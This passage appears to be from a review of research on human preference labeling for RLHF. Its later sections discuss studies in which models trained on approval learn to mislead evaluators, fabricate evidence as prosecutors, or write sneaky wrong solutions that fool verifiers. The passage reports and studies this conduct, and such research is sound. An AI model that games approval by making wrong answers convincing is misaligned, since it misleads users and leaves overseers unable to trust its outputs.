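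In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

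Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, while people who choose give more weight to the odds. Neither the price nor the choice is obviously the true preference. Economists who doubted the result repeated the experiment with stronger incentives, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that labelers rarely face. The reversals that Bansal and colleagues found between scores and direct comparisons of the same responses may have a similar cause.

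More thought would help people report settled preferences accurately, but if they form preferences while answering, it may only produce a preference that suits the question. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had shifted during a decision had returned to their starting point a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. A labeler can therefore think carefully, answer sincerely and still give a different answer the next week.

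Answers like these still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They distinguish this from answers with no preference behind them, such as a rating of a stock greeting, and from answers that change with wording or order, which a reward model should not learn. The distinction can affect results. When they removed the less consistent labelers from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

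### Defending the wrong response

People can also explain choices they did not make. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. As far as the researchers could tell, participants missed 87% of these swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

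Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found it with moral opinions too. A trick questionnaire reversed two of each person's answers, and 69% of people missed at least one of the changes. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

Wenbin Wu, in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to preference labeling. Fifty online workers each picked the better response in 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed a single response with the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request for reasons. In four of those ten cases, it was the response the worker had rejected. The page omitted the other response and the A and B labels.

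Workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. In one case, a user asked why people refer to Lucifer as the "morning star". The worker chose an answer explaining that people may have associated the Devil with Venus, which looks like a bright star in the morning. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the comparison with the moon and the sun, although the sun is never in the night sky.

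Wu had language models sort the workers' reasons by which response they fitted, with manual checks.

| What the worker wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| "This is not the answer I selected," or similar | 18 (9%) |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

Workers clearly defended the wrong response in 42 cases, far fewer than readers might infer from the 91% figure. In 69 cases, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. The workers who wrote vague praise may not have read the page closely either.

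Many workers may also have had no strong preference. Their choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who found two responses about equally good has little reason to object when shown the other one.

### Noticing a swap without objecting

People may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with pictures while measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In its first experiment, 41 people objected to 56% of the swaps. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 84%, including more than four in five of those they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair on average. Their pupils had widened at the swaps they didn't mention.

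Ten of the 41 people never objected, and nine of those said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key. One person reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway.

Wu's workers may really have missed more swaps, because pictures are probably easier to remember than two similar paragraphs, and Grassi and colleagues made people look at each picture for five seconds before explaining it. But nine of Wu's workers never objected during the task and then described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

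Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference in practice, because a worker who notices the swap and says nothing leaves the same wrong label in the data as one who doesn't notice. But developers don't swap people's choices in ordinary labeling, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The distinction also affects what the original labels mean, because people who notice a swap and stay quiet still know which response they preferred, and their first choice may be sound.

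### What a written reason can show

Whether or not they noticed the swaps, some of Wu's workers wrote plausible reasons for responses they had rejected. The reasons they gave after undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer therefore can't conclude from a fluent reason that the labeler thought of it before choosing. The labeler may have chosen on a hunch and then looked through the response for something to praise.

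Workers in the experiment always chose before giving their reasons, so the results do not show that asking for reasons is useless. Wu recommends testing methods in which labelers state their criteria before choosing.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In Quan's small experiment, described earlier, labelers agreed slightly more after judging five criteria, though chance could explain the difference. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, cite research in which reflection helped doctors diagnose more accurately and helped consumers report their preferences more accurately.

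Asking labelers for reasons could also make their judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. This is only indirect evidence of harm, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't wrong. But people who have to give reasons may put too much weight on qualities that are easy to describe. For example, it is easier for a labeler to write "it gives more detail" than to explain why one response has a better tone.

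Researchers could test whether explaining first helps labelers choose by giving the same preference queries to three groups. One would only choose, one would choose and then explain, and one would explain and then choose. If explaining first helps, the third group should be more accurate on queries with a known answer and more consistent when it sees the other queries again. Comparing the first two groups would show whether merely expecting to explain a choice makes people more careful.

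Written reasons can be useful even if they don't improve the choice, because they can show how a labeler understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean emotionally supportive to one person and easy to act on to another. Written reasons might reveal such differences, which test-retest consistency can't show.

### How wrong labels affect a reward model

If some labels reflect passing or careless judgments, developers need to know how much damage those labels do. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two small reward models on the full set. The test pairs kept their original labels.

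The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Wu also measured the average *margin*, which is how much higher that score is. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 32.6% were. Accuracy barely moved, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

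The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose 80 of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, so the gap between their scores should be 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 80/20). Swapping a random 22% of the labels leaves about 67 votes for A and 33 for B, which halves the gap to about 0.7. A still scores higher, so the accuracy test counts the pair as correct. The gap disappears only when half the labels are swapped.

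A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, then. If every gap shrank by half, the same response would still score highest, and a developer could double the scores to restore the gaps. Changes in the ranking are a better sign of damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so nearly as many of these changes must have corrected a ranking as spoiled one. With 30% swapped, 20% of the rankings changed, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

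Wu then used versions of the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and judged the picks with the version trained on the original labels. The benefit over picking at random shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared when half were wrong. But the model trained on half-wrong labels still scored its own picks steadily higher as the number of responses grew. A developer who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the picks were improving.

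Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, and the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed its ranking of only 23%, even though the training penalty is larger when a clear pair has the wrong label. According to Wu, a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs.

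This test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty because Wu reversed the label on every close pair, while labelers who guess get about half of them right. Real labels would be nearly that wrong only if something pushed labelers toward the same wrong answers, as a persuasive justification might. Commercial reward models are also much larger than the two in the experiment and may be less affected by errors, since the larger of the two was.

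### A model that asks about people's values

A developer can have a model ask labelers about their reasons instead of just collecting them. Blair and colleagues built a system that asks people what they value and then predicts their judgments. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the same two studies.

In the first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a blue figure move around a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different figure. The blue figure could pick apples, collect garbage or wander into a neighbor's orchard. Participants judged whether it behaved respectfully, which depends on what they mean by respect. The dialogue had five steps:

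1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the figure's movements into groups and shows a typical one from each. The participant says whether the figure acted respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.
2. A language model guesses what the participant is basing these judgments on and suggests other considerations. For example, it may guess that the figure should stay in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether it picks up garbage or steals apples.
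3. The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the other considerations matter. Anyone whose view has changed can go back and explain the first recordings again.
4. The model tries to predict the participant's judgments of further recordings and asks about the one it is least sure of. It is very unsure if it gives "respectful" a probability of 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, and nearly certain if the figures are 99% and 1%.
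5. With the whole conversation as its guide, the model predicts whether the participant would call new behavior respectful.

Participants then labeled 50 recordings, and the researchers checked the model's predictions against 20 of these labels. In the second study, nine people went through a similar dialogue about a self-driving car that must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. For comparison, the researchers had a model make predictions without the reflective part of the conversation.

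| Study | Participants | Accuracy without reflection | Accuracy with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behavior | 21 | 59% | 68% |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 53% | 65% |

(The figures for respectful behavior average the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.)

The 9-point gain in the first study is fairly well established (p = 0.002). The 12-point gain in the second is less certain (p = 0.05), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

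The dialogues also showed that people understood "respect" differently. Participants mentioned 12 considerations in judging it, and only one pair relied on the same set. One person cared only about whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven considerations each. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than chance, so pooling the labels had lost what each person meant by the word.

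Participants agreed more in the self-driving car study, where ordinary labels worked better than dialogue. A small network that was given each scenario's features and trained on 30 of a participant's labels predicted that participant's remaining labels with 79% accuracy. In the orchard study, 30 labels per person gave only 59%. Participants took about 18 minutes to complete the dialogue and 12 minutes to label 50 scenarios, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes. Dialogue therefore seems most worthwhile when people mean different things by the same word and a developer wants to predict each person's judgments.

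### Where the gain came from

The higher accuracy could mean that reflection gave people clearer views, or that they gave the model more information. In the 2024 paper, the comparison model received only the explanations from the first step. The 2025 version suggests that it also received examples like those in the fourth. Either way, it lacked people's answers about which considerations mattered. Those answers would help a model predict someone's judgments even if the person had not reconsidered anything.

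Only seven of 21 people in the orchard study and one of nine in the car study went back to revise their first explanations. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when it doesn't change them. Their results fit this conclusion, but a plain form with the question "Which of these considerations matter to you?" might have helped as much.

The order of events also favored the dialogue. Participants labeled the test recordings afterward, so if the dialogue had changed what they meant by respect, their earlier explanations would have fit the new labels less well. The system with reflection would then have scored higher even if the new meaning was no better than the old one. The researchers could have detected this by having participants label some recordings both before and after the dialogue.

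The tasks were also simpler than most preference queries. The orchard participants judged one recording at a time, and the car scenarios offered two outcomes with a short list of differences. Blair and colleagues recommend testing the method next in other settings, including language models.

### Returning to a judgment later

In Blair and colleagues' dialogue, people reconsider a judgment within minutes and without learning any new facts. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to reconsider a chatbot's answer after they had a chance to use it. Their browser extension, BITE, asked for ratings after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. When it later detected a related email, such as a hotel booking, it showed the person the original exchange and asked for new ratings.

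Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it collected both sets of ratings for 71 conversations. On average, the second set came 44 hours after the first.

| Rating | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Nearly all the change in ratings was toward a worse opinion of the answers. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain so after correcting for testing five ratings. The 71 conversations also came from just eight people, and homework accounted for 69% of all conversations BITE recorded, including those without a second rating.

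Interviews suggest that people often changed their minds because they had learned something. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another raised two ratings after reading several research papers on the same topic. However carefully they thought, labelers could not have given these later judgments when they first rated the responses, because they didn't yet have the information.

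The study had no group that rated the answers again without new experience, so it can't separate the effect of using an answer from the effect of time or rereading. An email on the same topic also doesn't show that someone acted on the answer. Still, researchers could adapt the method to preference queries by showing participants two travel plans, recording their choice, and asking again after the trip. Participants would know much more about the plan they had followed than about the other one, so their second judgment would not simply replace the first.

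### Whether the questions lead

Even a model used only to generate questions can influence people's answers. When Blair and colleagues' system suggests considering garbage, it draws attention to garbage, just as the robot's message drew attention to the laptop in Merker and colleagues' experiment. Several participants said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect, in some cases by raising things they had not thought of. At least one participant considered the suggestions but kept their original view.

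Repeated questions may affect people even when they aren't leading questions. One of BITE's users said the surveys had drawn their attention to how readily the chatbot agreed with people, and they became more skeptical of its praise. So some of the drop in ratings may come from being in the study. Asking people whether they would now rate an answer differently also suggests to them that they might.

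Researchers could test whether suggestions lead people by assigning the suggestions at random. Suppose the system suggests garbage to 100 people and stolen apples to another 100, and both groups then judge a figure that ignores garbage in its own orchard. If 60 people in the first group call this disrespectful and only 40 in the second do, the choice of suggestion accounts for the 20-point difference. A third group that hears only a neutral question, such as "What else matters to you here?", would show what people come up with on their own.

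Such a difference would not show whether the suggestion had misled people or reminded them of something they cared about. As with the robot's messages, the researchers could check by showing both groups both suggestions, then asking again a week later without showing either. Both groups might end up near 60, which would suggest a useful reminder, or near 40, which would suggest a temporary effect like the shifts that Simon and colleagues observed. If the groups stay 20 points apart, the order in which people saw the suggestions has had a lasting effect on their views, and the researchers would have no more reason to treat one group's answers as the real preference than the other's.

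The model's guesses about people's reasons need a separate test. A participant who reads that staying in one's own orchard seems to be "a key factor" may agree because it sounds right, much as some of Wu's workers defended a response they had rejected. Researchers could occasionally replace the guess with one that doesn't fit the participant's explanations, and tell participants afterwards. If people confirm the false guesses nearly as often as the real ones, their agreement is weak evidence of what they value, and researchers shouldn't use it to train a reward model.

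## When the model is trained on the approval of the people it persuades

When a model argues for its own answers, RLHF rewards whatever wording wins labelers' approval, so labelers will see more of that wording in the next round. The same can happen with a separate assistant if developers train it on labelers' ratings, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. In most of the experiments described so far, the justifications did not depend on how labelers responded to them, so a misleading one could spoil the labels collected with it but did not become more common.

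The model doesn't have to aim to mislead anyone for this to happen. Training only has to produce varied wordings, and labelers have to approve of some more than others. The change is welcome if they favor wording that makes an answer easier to check, but if they favor wording that makes right and wrong answers equally believable, approval will go up while labelers get worse at telling the two apart.

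### Quality and persuasiveness in one formula

The following model is an illustration, not a result from any experiment. It splits the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model into two parts:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + g × (persuasiveness of A − persuasiveness of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Persuasiveness here means anything in the text other than quality that influences labelers, and g is how strongly it influences them.

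Suppose A is ahead by 1 in quality, B is ahead by 2 in persuasiveness, and g is 0.6. The log-odds of a labeler picking A are 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so the labeler picks the better answer 45% of the time. If the answers were equally persuasive, the labeler would pick it 73% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer.

| Labelers voting | A and B equally persuasive | B more persuasive |
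|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 3 | 82% | 43% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 16% |

More labels make the result worse because all the labelers lean the same way.

A reward model that fits these labels will learn to score answers by quality plus 0.6 times persuasiveness. Suppose that, with the same amount of training, a language model could gain either 1 point of quality or 2 points of persuasiveness. Quality would add 1 to its reward and persuasiveness would add 1.2, so training would favor persuasiveness. If labelers checked more carefully and g fell from 0.6 to 0.4, persuasiveness would add only 0.8 and training would favor quality. The outcome also depends on what the model can still learn. If it can't find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

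### What people reward in an explanation

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities that predict which explanation people prefer. They used reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 1,367 math and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two models' answers. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from the scores.

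This produced eight lists of the five most influential qualities, one for each set of scores on each collection. Correctness is on all eight lists and completeness is on seven. Plausibility, which the researchers define as sounding right "regardless of truth", is on five. It is on all four lists for Chatbot Arena but only one of the four for MT-Bench, where most of the labelers were graduate students. People therefore reward correctness, but at least some also seem to reward sounding correct. The two are hard to separate in these data, because most correct explanations also sound right, and a judge who misses an error will give the explanation high scores for both.

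*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to a preference query. Language models read two arguments on the same side of a controversial topic, such as whether flu vaccination should be mandatory, then picked the better one and explained why. Online workers then compared explanations that different models had written for the same pick.

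The most persuasive explanations also argued against the option the model had rejected. Longer explanations did better too, while new information mattered less. Criticism and length aren't faults, since a labeler may need to hear about a real weakness in the rejected answer, but a model can produce both whether or not its choice is good. Elaraby and colleagues found no significant relation between how persuasive a model was and how often it picked the argument that people had rated higher. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote the most persuasive explanations, although GPT-4 picked the higher-rated argument more often in one of the two collections. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. It also measured which explanation workers found more persuasive, not whether an explanation changed their choice.

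Experience might protect labelers if they learned to distrust a model that often misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. People answered 30 questions, discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each, then answered those five again.

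| | Persuaded by a consistently right model | Persuaded by a consistently wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive when people got no feedback. Labelers usually don't find out whether their labels were right either. Arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This result is less encouraging than those of the debate experiments described earlier.

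Labelers may be harder to persuade than these participants, who could not look anything up. Conversation also persuaded people more than a short message that just stated an answer, and most written justifications fall between the two. Still, the results suggest a fairly cheap safeguard for factual queries. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and promptly tell labelers how they did on them.

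### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on imperfect approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, averaging 34 per program.

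The researchers trained small open models with three rewards. For the stories, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. That resembles how people check code, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, nearly as closely as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

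People then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Stories, reward from similar arguments | Stories, general reward | Programs |
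|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' accuracy | 57.1% → 41.5% | 59.2% → 51.8% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
| Wrong outputs approved (false-positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves became hardly any more accurate. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen progress in all three cases.

In terms of the formula above, training added about 1 to the log-odds that people would approve a wrong answer about a story, and about 0.8 for a wrong program. If only the worse answer gained from training, an increase of 1 would cancel A's lead in quality in the earlier example, and labelers would pick A 50% of the time instead of 73%. With the first reward, approval of wrong answers rose much more than approval overall, which suggests that people also accepted fewer right answers. That would explain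 why their accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed most of the full set.

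Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in the main runs. However, the story model was not rewarded for arguing clearly, and evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. For programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the code was correct.

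The experiment shows only the effect of optimizing against a fixed reward model that imitates human judgment, because nobody rated outputs during training. In practice, developers can collect new labels on the trained model's outputs. These labels might correct the reward model if labelers notice the new mistakes, or make it worse if they approve them.

### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the story model was given only a small part of each story during training, because the program cut the text off after about 480 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, it rated 86% to 88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score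 an argument only by how it sounded. In their own run with the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, gave it the full stories, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%. To check whether the newer model alone explained the gain, they also ran it with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement.

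The critics define reward hacking as a fall in accuracy while the reward rises. With the shortened stories, however, accuracy didn't fall, so the decline in the original experiment may have depended partly on the older model. The critics' definition is narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported, because people can approve more wrong answers while accuracy stays the same. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluation with people, so nobody knows whether their model's remaining mistakes became more convincing.

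They looked at the programming task in less detail. The setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on this task.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and say they withheld the stories from the reward model because real labelers have no time to check long sources. The point about labelers is reasonable, since Bai and colleagues didn't expect their labelers to check many facts either. Hiding most of a story from the model that has to answer questions about it is harder to defend, and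 the original paper did not mention doing so.

The formula helps explain the disagreement. In the original setup, the story model could gain little reward by improving the quality of its answers, so it was easier to gain reward by being persuasive. With the full text, it could gain a lot by being right. Some gain in accuracy may have been possible even in the original setup, since training on true correctness did improve accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge when a task is beyond the model and the reward can't detect mistakes, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

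### Evidence from other training runs

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common. On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% for unverified claims to 9.8% for vague wording. These figures describe what the model wrote and don't show whether anyone believed it.

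In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) removed quality from the reward almost entirely. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and earned reward for moving an AI juror toward conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims it didn't support. When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main models raised it to 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

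Sound methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish them from fabrication, so training could increase both. The trained models also got worse at recognizing their own fabrications when asked whether a claim was true, so a developer can't rely on a model trained this way to check its own justifications. Combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones worked best. Teaching models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. Since the juror was an AI, the experiment can't show how many of the false claims would have persuaded a person.

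Another approach is to delay the feedback until people know how the advice turned out. In a marketplace study with human participants, *RLHS* (2025) found that satisfaction with an ordinary RLHF model dropped sharply once people saw the outcomes. A model trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account served users' actual goals better, although the ordinary model scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction. This fits the two-week chatbot study described earlier, in which people's opinions of answers mostly fell over time. For preference labels, the method would work best on answers whose consequences a labeler can observe or a developer can simulate, such as purchase recommendations.

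### Explanations that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make explanations easier to check by training a model against a much weaker one. A large model (the *prover*) writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and a small one (the *verifier*) estimates whether each solution is right. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

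The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The training alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to earn more reward in both roles against the new verifier.

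Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The top solution is 0.3 above average. It earns the helpful prover 0.3 if it is right and costs it 0.3 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. Ordinary approval training would give the same reward in either case. (The two solutions below average get −1 whether they are right or wrong, so the reward still puts a lot of weight on being convincing. A version that put correctness first trained less well.)

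A sneaky solution that fools the verifier becomes a training example in the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again. The training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, even when a model wrote them to deceive it.

To test whether this also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get correct answers as on those from the starting model. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy improved over the rounds and ended about level with their accuracy on the starting model's solutions. The training therefore improved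 the model while preserving people's ability to check its work.

The helpful prover, however, improved only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final share of problems solved at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. The same pilot tested a prover trained only to win the verifier's approval, the closest equivalent to ordinary RLHF. People's accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly. Given the small sample and the order of the rounds, this neither confirms nor contradicts Wen and colleagues'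 result.

Training for correctness alone seems to have helped people in Wen and colleagues' experiment and harmed them in this one. But in both cases, the training did not reward the model for explaining itself well. Removing the reward for persuasion makes a model less likely to mislead people, but it does not give them an explanation they can use.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss in performance by training two separate models. The solver learns only to solve problems, and the *translator* rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. In their tests with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim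 and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

Both methods need an answer key during training to determine whether to reward or penalize a convincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues hope to extend their method to less clear-cut tasks, including human preference data. But for a question like the one about the gold and silver necklaces, the answer key would consist of people's preferences, including any that a persuasive explanation had already changed.
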